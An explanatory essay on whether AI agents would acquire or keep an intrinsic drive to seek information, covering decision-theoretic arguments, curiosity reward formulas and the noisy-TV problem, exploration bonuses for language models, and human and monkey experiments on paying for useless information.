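Seeking whatever removes the most uncertainty is a natural shortcut, but it can work very badly. Suppose an agent can look up one of two answers. The first is a coin toss, and a wrong guess about it loses 1 unit. The second is 90% likely to be yes, and a wrong guess loses 500. Looking up the first removes 1 bit of uncertainty and saves half a unit on average, while looking up the second removes only 0.47 bits but saves 50 units. An agent that chooses the lookup that removes more uncertainty therefore gets 1% of the available benefit, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves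 that this share can be arbitrarily small in problems of this form.

Too much weight on information can also hurt an agent over a long run of choices. *Curiosity is Knowledge* and *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, both from 2026, study agents that choose actions by adding expected information to expected reward. In the experiments of *Curiosity is Knowledge*, some weight on information was necessary, but more than the necessary amount led to wasteful queries and lower returns. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* reports that when the reward stays fixed, seeking information for its own sake is a disadvantage until designers scale it to match the likely error in the agent's estimates, after which it neither helps nor hurts.

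*What Information Buys in Active Inference* finds, however, that when goals change, properly scaled information-seeking does better than exploring only what matters to the present goal. An assistant that gets a new task every hour is closer to this case than the cheesecake eater is. But the advantage is over that particular way of exploring, and an agent that expected its goals to change could seek broad knowledge for that reason alone.

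### From ideal agents to trained ones

Yudkowsky and Soares' prediction is about superintelligence, and they are less sure about less capable AIs. They write that language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values" as humans did. They add that if developers reward an AI early on for exploring at random, it might develop its own instincts and desires about information, which they expect to look quite unlike human curiosity.

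Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a mind with 200 strange preferences, including one for code that uses memory elegantly. That preference was once useful for some other goal, and training fixed it in place before the mind outgrew the need for it. A liking for new information could arise in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares are most confident that AIs won't care about curiosity in its human form, but an agent without it could still give up points to read a file it cannot use.

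Some evidence suggests that training pushes agents towards exploring only as much as the information is worth. Lidayan and colleagues repeated a standard experiment in which a network with memory plays many short games, each with ten pulls on two slot machines. One machine pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the network has to find out which is which. Early in training, it tried the other machine more often than was worthwhile, but training for reward alone gradually reduced this. In these games, however, a needless pull on the wrong machine loses 0.8 of a payout on average, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that lose almost nothing by opening one more file.

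An agent with limited abilities may also do better if it doesn't calculate what information is worth. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) notes that designers of such agents can get better results by giving them goals that differ from the designers' own. For example, a program that can plan only three steps ahead can't calculate the benefit of a ten-step detour to an unexplored room, but a liking for new rooms could lead it there. The case for pure calculation is therefore weakest early in training, when agents are least capable.

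### Whether an agent would keep its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if an agent acquired an intrinsic drive to gather information on the way to becoming very capable, it would quite likely get rid of that drive later. They also think that a capable agent without the drive would never choose to add it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain nothing by coming to enjoy it. They compare this to giving a driver a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't help the driver, who might end up opening and closing the door all day. They also imagine offering the capacity for happiness to an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. The AI correctly predicts that it would enjoy being happy and would never want to go back, but it declines because it would spend resources on happiness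 that could have gone into cubes. A person would likewise refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even though they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

The argument for removing curiosity is based on efficiency. An agent can get more of whatever it wants by wasting less, and human-style curiosity wastes effort on things like useless puzzle games. So an AI that started out with a curiosity drive "might well choose to replace it" with a calculation of what information is worth.

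But an agent that values information as an end would not see the puzzle games as waste. Suppose an agent values each bit at 2 units, like the one in the two-box game. It would earn 90 units and learn 20 useless bits if it kept its taste for information, or earn 100 units and learn none of those bits if it removed the taste. By its present values, keeping the taste is worth 130 units and removing it is worth 100, so it will keep the taste for the same reason that the cube-maker turns down happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect AIs to make their pursuit of information more efficient only "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way".

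Knowing where a drive came from does not necessarily weaken it. A reader of Soares's essay describes their survival instinct as a rule of thumb that their mind has absorbed because dead people cannot achieve anything. They would accept death if it served the goals they care about, but all else being equal, they would still prefer to live. An agent could similarly learn that its liking for information began as a by-product of training and still like information.

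An agent might give up its curiosity for the sake of knowledge. Suppose that without its curiosity it would be so much more productive that its work would turn up 60 extra bits along the way. Removing the curiosity would then be worth 220 by the agent's present values, so the agent should remove it. A scientist might take a dull administrative job for the same reason, if it led to more discoveries overall. The reasoning fails if the agent values the activity of finding out as well as the knowledge, because its successor would no longer be doing that activity for its own sake.

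All of this assumes that the agent gives the taste some weight when it compares plans. It might give none to a mere habit of looking before every choice. An agent that noticed such a habit and saw no value in it would have reason to break it and none to protect it. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is most convincing for drives of this kind, provided that the agent can alter itself or influence its own training. Where it can't, the decision falls to its developers, who can penalize needless searches in training, as Tang and colleagues did.

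## The case that a drive for information has to be designed in

Since 1990, engineers have built curiosity into learning programs by rewarding them for surprises and discoveries as well as for the task. Some researchers think that an agent will not be curious unless somebody does this, which is why Nagel calls AlphaZero incurious. If they are right, developers who don't want an agent to have an information drive can leave out these rewards.

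Schmidhuber (2008) argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that engineers should "prewire" the drive. He grants that a learning algorithm with unlimited computing power would discover curiosity for itself, to the extent that it helped. But a real program can carry out only so many operations a second, and in many tasks it must act for a long time before it receives any reward. Building in the drive saves the computation needed to discover it. This argument has weakened as training runs have grown, and it allows that an agent with enough training could become curious without being designed to be. However, an algorithm that discovers curiosity only as far as it helps may explore only as a means to other goals, without acquiring an intrinsic drive.

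### Three formulas for curiosity

An engineer who wants a curious agent usually adds a second reward to the first. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total at step $t$ as

$$r_t=r^{e}_t+\beta\,r^{i}_t,$$

where $r^e$ is the reward for the task, $r^i$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Designs differ mainly in how they compute $r^i$.

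Schmidhuber's design of 1990 rewards prediction error. The agent keeps a model $f$ that predicts its next observation from its present observation $o_t$ and its action $a_t$, and it earns the size of its mistake:

$$r^{i}_t=\lVert o_{t+1}-f(o_t,a_t)\rVert^2.$$

An agent rewarded for its model's prediction errors gets more reward in an unfamiliar room than in a corridor it can predict perfectly. This design assumes that the model will improve wherever its errors are large, which Schmidhuber later called optimistic.

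In 1991 he proposed rewarding the improvement itself, which researchers now call learning progress. A simple version, of the kind that Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, compares the model's error before and after an update:

$$r^{i}_t=\lVert o_{t+1}-f_{\text{old}}(o_t,a_t)\rVert^2-\lVert o_{t+1}-f_{\text{new}}(o_t,a_t)\rVert^2.$$

A 1995 design measures the change in the agent's beliefs directly. Let $p(\theta\mid D)$ be the probability that the agent gives to each account $\theta$ of how its world works, based on the data $D$ it has so far. When it observes $o$, it earns

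$$r^{i}=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid D,o)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid D,o)}{p(\theta\mid D)}.$$

The information gain from an observation is zero if the agent's beliefs stay the same, and it grows the more they change. Its average over the possible observations is the expected information gain in bits.

### Watching static

Suppose an agent watches one pixel of a television that shows only static. In every frame the pixel is equally likely to be white (1) or black (0), whatever it was before. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and an agent that predicts $p$ has an average squared error of

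$$0.25+(p-0.5)^2.$$

Let the agent start by predicting 0.9, and let each round of training halve the distance between its prediction and 0.5.

| Round | Prediction | Prediction error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.41 | – |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.2525 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.2506 | 0.0019 |

By round 4 the agent has almost nothing left to learn, but a reward for prediction error stays at about 0.25 per frame indefinitely. A reward for learning progress falls to zero, and its total never exceeds 0.16 however long the agent watches. A reward for information gain also shrinks, because although each frame carries one bit of surprise, after 100 frames each new one gives an ideal learner less than a hundredth of a bit about how often the pixel is white.

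Suppose there is a second television whose pixel is always white, and the agent first predicts 0.1 for it and closes half the gap in each round. The agent's error there falls from 0.81 to about 0.20 in one round. An agent rewarded for prediction error will then switch to the static, although it still has more to learn from the white screen. An agent rewarded for learning progress would get about 0.15 for another round at the white screen and 0.12 for a first round at the static, so it would stay at the white screen, where it is learning more.

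Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and it does affect trained programs. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) reports that randomly coloured walls in a maze attracted some agents that were rewarded for prediction error, and that such agents were worse at finding the right exit. Rewarding agents for learning about the hidden state of the maze reduced the problem. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a program with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as a program that only pursued a goal. But the noise lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other program. A designed bonus can therefore make an agent spend a lot of time on useless observations and still do its job fairly well.

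### Repairs and new traps

Learning progress is hard to measure because one noisy observation can make an improved model look worse. Hou and colleagues show that a reward based on a single earlier version of the model can be negative even when the agent has learned something. They instead train a second network to estimate the earlier model's average error, then subtract the new model's error from that estimate. Under the assumptions of their proof, this reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. In noisy versions of a 3D maze, agents with this reward explored more places than agents with competing bonuses.

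How the agent learns also matters. Suppose the agent in front of the static always moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest frame. The frame differs from the estimate by 0.5 on average, so the estimate moves by an average of 0.05 each time and never settles. If the reward were for how much the agent's model changes, the agent would keep earning reward from static forever, just as it does with prediction error. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards and found that simple rewards for the amount of learning worked most reliably with learners that take smaller steps when they stop making progress.

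Information gain fails in a different way when the agent can create new facts. In Belikov's example, an agent rewarded for learning about the present state of the world can throw a fair die and look at it forever, gaining about 2.6 bits each time, while an agent rewarded only for learning the die's fixed probabilities will lose interest. Belikov doubts that changing the agent can fully solve the problem, and suggests giving it limited energy so that it has to leave the die to find food.

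People are usually curious about something more specific than these formulas describe. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a person reading a novel who wonders why there is dark fluid on a wall. The reader wants that one answer, stops wanting it once they find it, and later goes back to the bookshop for another book that will raise new questions. Ady and colleagues argue that existing designs for curious machines don't show the full range of this behaviour. An engineer can therefore give an agent a drive for information that isn't much like a reader's curiosity.

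### Which reward suits which world

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulation. The agents explored generated environments, each with 100 places and most with four rooms joined by corridors. They had perfect memory and planned with a model they built as they explored. At first, their only task was to collect intrinsic reward, and the six rewards led to quite different behavior even after the agents knew an environment thoroughly.

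| Reward | What earns it | Behaviour once the environment is known |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Places the agent has seldom visited | Visits everywhere about equally |
| Surprise | Moves whose results its model thought unlikely | Stays where results are random |
| Information gain | Changes to its model | Acts at random, since nothing earns a reward |
| Empowerment | Places that offer many actions with distinct, predictable results | Stays where it has most options |
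| Maximum occupancy | Unlikely results and varied actions | Favours randomness and many options |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | Places that are hard to reach from elsewhere | Visits everywhere about equally |

Gruaz and colleagues scored the agents on how many places they discovered, how accurate their models became and how evenly they spread their visits. In plain environments, agents that sought novelty, surprise or information gain discovered places about equally well. Novelty seekers did best when one room was a "sink" with 50 extra ways in. Agents that sought surprise or information gain were driven to try every action, and many actions led them back to the sink. When a room instead had 50 extra ways out, those agents built better models because they kept returning to try the exits, while novelty seekers avoided places they had already seen. When a room made the results of actions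 partly random, agents that sought surprise or maximum occupancy tended to stay there.

The layout of the maze could reverse the ranking of rewards. Novelty was one of the best rewards for discovering places and building a model in a maze that ran in a straight line, but one of the worst in a maze that branched like a tree. Empowerment did badly throughout because the agents didn't yet know what they could do in unexplored places, and so treated those places as if they offered no options. Gruaz and colleagues point out that researchers originally meant empowerment to guide agents towards control, and usually assumed that the agents already knew how their world worked.

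Across another 135 types of environment, information gain was the best single reward for discovery and accuracy, and novelty was the best for even coverage. An equal mixture of the two was close to the best on all three measures. Mixtures also did well when the researchers added an ordinary reward for the agents to find, whether it was there from the start or appeared later.

These results support Schmidhuber's practical advice, since a simple built-in reward can be useful in many different worlds. They don't show that an agent with a goal needs one, because Gruaz and colleagues did not compare their curious agents with agents that planned their exploration around a task. The results also show that the reward formula affects how long a drive lasts. An agent rewarded only for information gain has nothing left to seek in a world it understands, while a novelty seeker keeps returning to places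 where it can't learn anything. This is wasteful in a fixed world but helps the agent notice new rewards in a changing one.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers have also applied these methods to language models, where it is harder to decide what counts as new. The method in *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers it was unlikely to write, capped at a set fraction of the ordinary reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can inflate such measures of surprise by writing incoherent text, just as static inflates them in a maze. The survey also lists a method that rewards only the model's confidence in its own answers, so an "intrinsic" reward does not always reward curiosity.

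Designers generally keep these bonuses small. *Count Counts* (2025) filters its bonus because rewarding novelty throughout an answer would encourage "aimless exploration". *What You Think is What You See* (2026), a study of agents that act on images, reports the best results with a curiosity reward weight between 0.1 and 0.3.

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bonus that a model receives when it solves a problem correctly and has successfully consulted a textbook at least once. The bonus shrinks during training but stays above zero so that the model still has some reason to consult the textbook. A separate adjustment gives less credit for unproductive consultations. Of all these bonuses, this one seems the most likely to teach a model to look things up needlessly, because it rewards the act of consulting a source.

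### Five requirements for a curious agent

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically". Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors. When someone uses a language model, its weights stay fixed, and it turns the text in front of it into probabilities for the next word. Drawing more samples, searching through several lines of reasoning or fetching documents changes the model's input or which of its outputs the agent uses. None of this changes the model itself. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it meets these requirements:

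1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once.
5. In open-ended work, it also decides for itself what to investigate.

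The first four are enough for curiosity about a subject that someone else chose. For example, an agent studying a new material might hold several hypotheses, predict the result of each possible experiment under each one, and run the experiment that best distinguishes them. It would then revise its hypotheses and use them to choose the next experiment. An agent that merely generated many ideas and tested them in an arbitrary order would not count as curious, even if it recorded its failures.

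The first requirement rules out bonuses like the one in *CDE*. A model's output can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to how much information it has about the world. Rewarding surprising answers may make the model's writing more varied and help it find better solutions, but it doesn't reward the model for learning how anything outside it behaves. This criticism is persuasive, so "curiosity-driven" training of this kind is poor evidence that a model has become curious about its surroundings.

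Amayuelas and colleagues respond to the objection that a model already learns during a task, because its predictions improve as evidence accumulates in its context. They accept that this can meet the first two requirements. But they reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the evidence drops out of its context.

Another objection is that agents with tools interact with the world by running commands and reading the results. They reply that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, and cite a study in which agents discovered information and then failed to act on it. A third objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. They answer that it usually does so between tasks, which is too late to affect what the agent investigates next.

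They say a system called WorldLLM meets the first four requirements without changing any weights, by keeping hypotheses in ordinary language, revising them after each observation and choosing actions that test them. Another system, AutoDiscovery, rewards experiments according to how much the results change a model's belief in a hypothesis.

### Architecture and preference

A network with fixed weights can still behave purposefully. A finished chess program, for example, chooses its moves based on the position and with a clear aim. A language model could likewise have a consistent preference for opening unread files, even though its exact words vary from one run to the next.

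Meeting the requirements is also different from having an information drive. Suppose a language-model agent consistently gives up one unit to look in the two boxes after its choice is locked, then forgets what it saw when its context ends. It fails the fourth requirement, but it has given up a unit for information it can't use. A person with severe amnesia could similarly be desperate to know what is in a parcel and forget the answer an hour later. Remembering the answer would show that the person had learned it, but wanting to know doesn't require remembering.

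An agent could also appear to meet the first four requirements without having a drive. A program whose only goal was a stronger alloy might run the same experiments as the curious one, because better predictions would lead it to the alloy sooner. Amayuelas and colleagues say that an agent is not curious if task reward alone drives its choices, but an observer of the laboratory might not be able to tell the two programs apart.

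They do propose a behavioural test. When several actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should choose the most informative one, and should stop doing so when researchers remove its intrinsic signal. This could reveal a slight preference for information, but not how much the agent would sacrifice for it, because choosing the informative action gives up almost nothing. The second half of the test also assumes there is a separate signal to remove. If ordinary training had spread a preference for information throughout a network's weights, there might be no such signal, and the agent could fail the test despite having a strong drive.

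Amayuelas and colleagues partly allow for this. They call their definition "computational, not behavioral", and say that when the relevant processes may be hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. By that standard, their general claim that current agents are not curious is too strong. Their evidence concerns systems whose designs they could inspect, and it can't rule out a preference that shows only in an agent's choices.

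An earlier experiment suggests that curiosity can arise without anyone writing it into the reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a program that learned an intrinsic reward for training new agents. Each agent had a lifetime of 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal, which stayed in one place throughout that lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The program learned to reward agents for going to places they had not visited, and this trained them more efficiently than a standard bonus for rarely visited places. Once an agent found the goal, the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration. Although the engineers designed the agents to receive an intrinsic reward, they did not specify what it should reward.

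### When the bonus stops

Designers often want an exploration bonus to disappear eventually. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus can bias an agent away from the best solution to its task, and recommends rewards that fade as the agent understands its environment better. Whether the trained agent still wants information depends partly on when training ends.

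Suppose an agent loses 0.02 in reward each time it looks for information but receives a bonus of 0.05 for looking. A useless look then earns a net 0.03, so training encourages the habit. If the developers remove the bonus and keep training, each useless look loses 0.02 and training starts to discourage the habit. If they remove the bonus and stop training at the same time, there is no further training to discourage it. This is the case for a model trained with the textbook bonus until the end, since its designers never reduce the bonus to zero during training.

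Experiments show that exploratory skills can outlast the training that produced them. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), an agent explored one map of a 3D game with curiosity as its only reward. The researchers then trained it to reach a goal on another map with different textures. It learned faster and got more reward than an agent that started from scratch with both the curiosity and goal rewards. This shows it had learned to explore well, but because exploring also helped it find the goal, the result doesn't show that it wanted to explore for its own sake.

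*URLB* (2021) gave agents up to two million steps of practice with intrinsic rewards, then 100,000 steps of training on a task. These agents did not always do better than agents that started the task from random weights. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) notes that agents may forget how to explore because training on the new task quickly overwrites what they learned.

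Some designers work to prevent this forgetting. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) kept the agent's exploratory policy unchanged and added it to the new policy learned for each task. The agent explored at first, and the task policy gradually took over as the agent found rewards. The researchers had to preserve the exploratory behaviour deliberately, which suggests that ordinary training on a task can wear it away, at least when exploring stops helping.

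None of these experiments tested whether agents keep preferring information after the bonus is removed. They measured how quickly agents learned new tasks, how well they performed or how much they explored, and exploring could still earn the agents reward. A direct test would train two otherwise identical agents, one with the bonus and one without, then switch the bonus off and see whether only the first would still give up reward for an observation it could not use.

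## Experiments in which people and monkeys pay for information they cannot use

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long run tests of this kind in which a person or monkey chooses between two gambles with similar prizes. One gamble soon produces a signal that shows what the prize will be. The other produces a similar-looking signal that is unrelated to the prize. The subject can't change the prize after choosing, so the early news is as useless as a look in the two-box game once the choice is locked. Researchers can measure how much of the prize a subject will give up for the news by making the informative gamble's prizes smaller.

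### Monkeys that want to know about their water

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) had two rhesus macaques choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey received either a large or a small drink of water, with even odds. One colour led to a symbol whose shape showed which drink was coming, and the other led to a symbol with a random shape. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other chose it almost every time.

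Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a second version to test whether the monkeys had used the warning to get more out of the drink, for example by tensing their cheeks to swish the water around. In this version, another symbol always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived, so both options left time to prepare and differed only in whether the monkeys learned the size at once or after a delay. They still preferred to learn at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so they were not just choosing a colour they liked.

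Neither monkey had to give anything up for the news, so these results show a preference but not its strength. In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (2015), monkeys reliably gave up some of their water to learn early how a gamble had turned out.

### What 565 people and four monkeys paid

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, designed a task for 565 people and a matching one for four macaques. Each person chose between two offers 150 times. Each offer showed four stacks of one-cent coins, and the computer picked one stack at random as the prize. The offer's colour showed whether it was informative. After an informative offer, the screen highlighted the winning stack and stated the prize. After an uninformative offer, the screen read "You won ? coins!"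 and the person never learned the result of that trial, because the money came as a lump sum at the end. The instructions stated that the information had no effect on payment. The colours swapped meanings about halfway through.

The monkeys chose by looking at sets of bars that stood for amounts of juice. Whichever offer they chose, they always saw the result shortly before they drank, so they had time to prepare.

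People chose the informative offer over the uninformative one 69% of the time. To measure how much they valued the information, the researchers compared pairs of offers with different average prizes and found the difference at which people were equally likely to choose either one. On average, people would give up 1.00 cent for the information, or 17% of the mean expected reward. One monkey would give up 0.048 ml of juice, or 16% of its mean expected reward.

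People and monkeys gave up more for the information when uncertainty was higher, but uncertainty can mean several things. The researchers used three kinds of offer to separate these meanings. In a safe offer, all four stacks were the same height. In a 50/50 offer, two stacks were four coins above the average and two were four coins below it. In a 25/50/25 offer, one stack was four coins above the average, one was four below and two were average.

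| Offer | Standard deviation | Range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 coins | 0 coins | 0 bits |
| 25/50/25 | 2.8 coins | 8 coins | 1.5 bits |
| 50/50 | 4 coins | 8 coins | 1 bit |

An agent that valued every bit equally, like the one in the two-box game, would pay most to learn the result of a 25/50/25 offer. People and monkeys instead valued information most for 50/50 offers, which have fewer bits to learn but prizes that typically differ more from the average. A model based on standard deviation, which measures that difference, predicted their choices better than models based on range or entropy. So if people have an information drive, bits are the wrong unit for measuring it, at least when the information is about money.

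Three of the monkeys also did a version in which a clock on each offer showed when the information would come. They valued the information most when it came early and they would otherwise have had to wait a long time for it. In a separate experiment, 210 people preferred, on average, to learn their prize at once rather than about 12 seconds later.

Both the people and the monkeys valued information more when the offer was risky, even though most of the people avoided risky offers and most of the monkeys sought them. A taste for gambling therefore doesn't explain these results.

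### Paying to learn a certain outcome

One result casts some doubt on the idea that people were paying for information. On average, they would give up 1.06 cents to learn about uncertain prizes, but also 0.72 cents to learn about prizes that were already certain, where there was nothing to find out. For example, if all four stacks held six coins, the prize had to be six coins.

Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted an extra visual cue, or confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. The monkeys could confirm their reward by tasting it. People may also have paid more because "You won 6 coins!" is nicer to read than a question mark. The 17% figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of what people will pay for information itself. If they paid the 0.72 cents for something else, only the other 0.34 cents, about 6% of the average prize, reflects a desire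 to resolve uncertainty.

The rise from 0.72 to 1.06 cents is better evidence of such a desire than the total price, but it was much clearer in the group than in individuals. The estimated effect of uncertainty was positive in 60% of people, but statistically significantly positive in only 12% and significantly negative in 2%. It was significantly positive in all four monkeys, which did far more trials.

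An earlier study, *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), also found that people will pay a little for information they cannot use. Forty people played a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with even odds. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose between two sets of cards. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the other, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only from a win, so nobody could end up with a net loss.

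People chose the informative set on 44% of trials. They usually took it when it was free, chose it less often as the price rose, and still sometimes bought it for 5 cents. They gave up 2.87% of their available winnings, about a quarter of the roughly 11% they would have given up by buying the information every time. In a second experiment, 40 other people gave up 2.75%.

### What the brain recordings add

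In their 2009 experiment, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. They likewise fired more when the informative target appeared alone and less when the uninformative one did. This response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was stronger on days when the monkey chose information more often.

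In the 2024 experiment, researchers recorded from 375 neurons in the lateral habenula, a small and evolutionarily ancient structure that influences dopamine neurons. They also recorded from 294 neurons in the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula. Many habenula neurons fired less when the monkey placed a higher overall value on an offer, including its juice, information and timing. Pallidum neurons more often reflected only some of these factors. One responded to information but not to juice, and another did the reverse. When a habenula neuron's response to an offer indicated a lower value than the researchers' model predicted, the monkey was also less likely to choose that offer.

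The researchers then passed a weak current through the habenula for half a second while a monkey was considering an offer. Stimulation during the second of the two offers made the monkeys choose that offer less often, as if it contained 0.164 ml less juice for one animal and 0.036 ml less for the other. Stimulation during the first offer had no detectable effect, perhaps because the monkeys usually decided after seeing both. The experiment shows that the habenula can influence decisions in which monkeys trade juice for information, but not that it produces the desire for information, because the current reduced the value of the whole offer.

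Elsewhere in the brain, information and reward are more separate. *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* reports that neurons in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, encoded the two "in orthogonal manners", meaning that a neuron's response to more water did not predict its response to information. These neurons did not combine the two, although the monkeys did when they chose. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, similarly found that neurons there, in a different task, encoded the value of whichever feature of an option the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other features.

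*A neural network for information seeking* (White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence for a system devoted to seeking information. It describes neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the basal ganglia whose activity rose, or in some cells fell, until a monkey learned whether it would get juice. The change peaked just before a symbol that would reveal the answer or, if no symbol would reveal it, just before the juice was due. When the activity spontaneously increased, the monkey tended to look towards objects associated with the uncertainty, and drugs that disrupted the network made monkeys less motivated to seek information.

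These recordings make it hard to dismiss the monkeys' choices as a quirk of one task, but they can't show that monkeys value information for its own sake. Dopamine neurons also respond to a symbol that predicts a large drink, and the monkey presumably cares about that symbol only because of the drink. A brain could likewise treat information as rewarding only because of what it leads to.

### Confusion and boredom

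The simplest objection, that people mistakenly think the informative option pays more, doesn't explain why they paid more for information when the outcome was more uncertain. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues asked their participants afterwards what the colours had meant, with "number of coins awarded" among the wrong answers. Those who correctly said that colour showed whether they would learn the outcome drove the rise in price with uncertainty. Confusion also doesn't fully explain why people paid for information when the outcome was already certain, because people who had understood the colours did so too.

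People might understand the instructions and still misjudge what they earn. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by letting 99 people learn the payoffs from experience. Some chose between "Find Out Now", which revealed at once whether they had won, and "Keep It Secret", which made them wait 20 seconds. Finding out at once earned 40 points on average, and waiting earned 60. Others chose between a square and a triangle with the same two average payoffs, but neither shape gave early information about the outcome.

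The odds of choosing the worse-paying option were 1.76 times as high when it came with early news. People in both groups chose that option less as they gained experience, but the difference between the groups showed no sign of shrinking. Someone who pays for early news only by mistake should stop after learning the true payoffs. The two groups also gave similar estimates of how much each option paid.

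A second experiment, with 253 students, again found that early news made people more likely to choose the worse option, with odds 1.46 times as high. This time, students' estimates during the task were somewhat less accurate when one option was informative, and the errors made the worse option look better. Later estimates showed no consistent bias of this kind. Misjudgment may therefore slightly increase how much people give up for information, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they do so.

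Another possible explanation is that people get bored and stop paying attention when the cards mean nothing, and so value the uninformative option less. Bennett and colleagues tried to prevent this by occasionally replacing a card with a white X and taking a dollar from anyone who didn't press a key within 1.5 seconds. People responded about 97% of the time, and no less reliably for the meaningless cards. They were still watching those cards, though they could have found them duller.

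### Looking forward to good news

Economists call the pleasure of looking forward to a reward savouring, and its unpleasant counterpart dread. Savouring may be part of why people want early news, but it doesn't explain the preference by itself. Suppose someone has an even chance of getting a treat, and looking forward to a treat they are sure to get is worth $A$. If they don't know the result, they look forward to the treat half as much every time, which is worth $A/2$. If they find out early, they get $A$ half the time and nothing the other half, which also averages $A/2$.

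Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, propose that surprise makes anticipation stronger. In their model, the weight a person gives to anticipation is

$$\eta=\eta_0+c\,|\delta|,$$

where $\eta_0$ is the ordinary weight, $\delta$ is how much better or worse the news is than expected, and $c$ sets the effect of surprise. If a treat is worth 1 unit and its chance rises from a half to certainty, then $\delta$ is about 0.5. The informed person's average pleasure is now $(\eta_0+0.5c)A/2$, while the uninformed person's is $\eta_0A/2$. Finding out early is therefore worth an extra $cA/4$, although it brings no more treats.

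The model predicts that information should matter more when people have longer to savour it. Iigaya and colleagues tested this with 14 heterosexual men who had an even chance of seeing an erotic picture after a delay. The men were indifferent to early news when the delay was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but preferred it when the delay was 20 or 40 seconds. Another 31 men showed the same pattern when the delay varied randomly from trial to trial. In the model, people are indifferent at short delays because surprise also strengthens dread, so the pain of learning there will be no picture cancels out the pleasure of learning there will be one.

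Iigaya and colleagues also use the model to explain a 2011 experiment in which macaques chose between targets that led to informative symbols always, half the time or never. The macaques preferred the targets that did so more often. Habenula neurons responded differently to the same symbol depending on which target had come before it. The original researchers took this as a sign that the brain tracks information as a reward. Iigaya and colleagues reproduce the choices and the neural responses with the model, in which the monkey values only water and the anticipation of water.

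This is a serious rival to an information drive, but it fits some of the 2024 results less well. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be $m+4$ or $m-4$ coins and people savour every coin. The surprise is 4 either way, so the average boost from early news is

$$\tfrac12\cdot4c(m+4)+\tfrac12\cdot4c(m-4)=4cm$$

for each unit of savouring. Raising the average prize $m$ should therefore make the news more valuable. In the data, the price rose significantly with the average prize in only 4% of people, compared with 12% for uncertainty. It rose with the average prize in two monkeys and fell in another. The human test was a weak one, since average prizes ranged only from five to seven coins, but the monkeys' results are harder to square with savouring alone.

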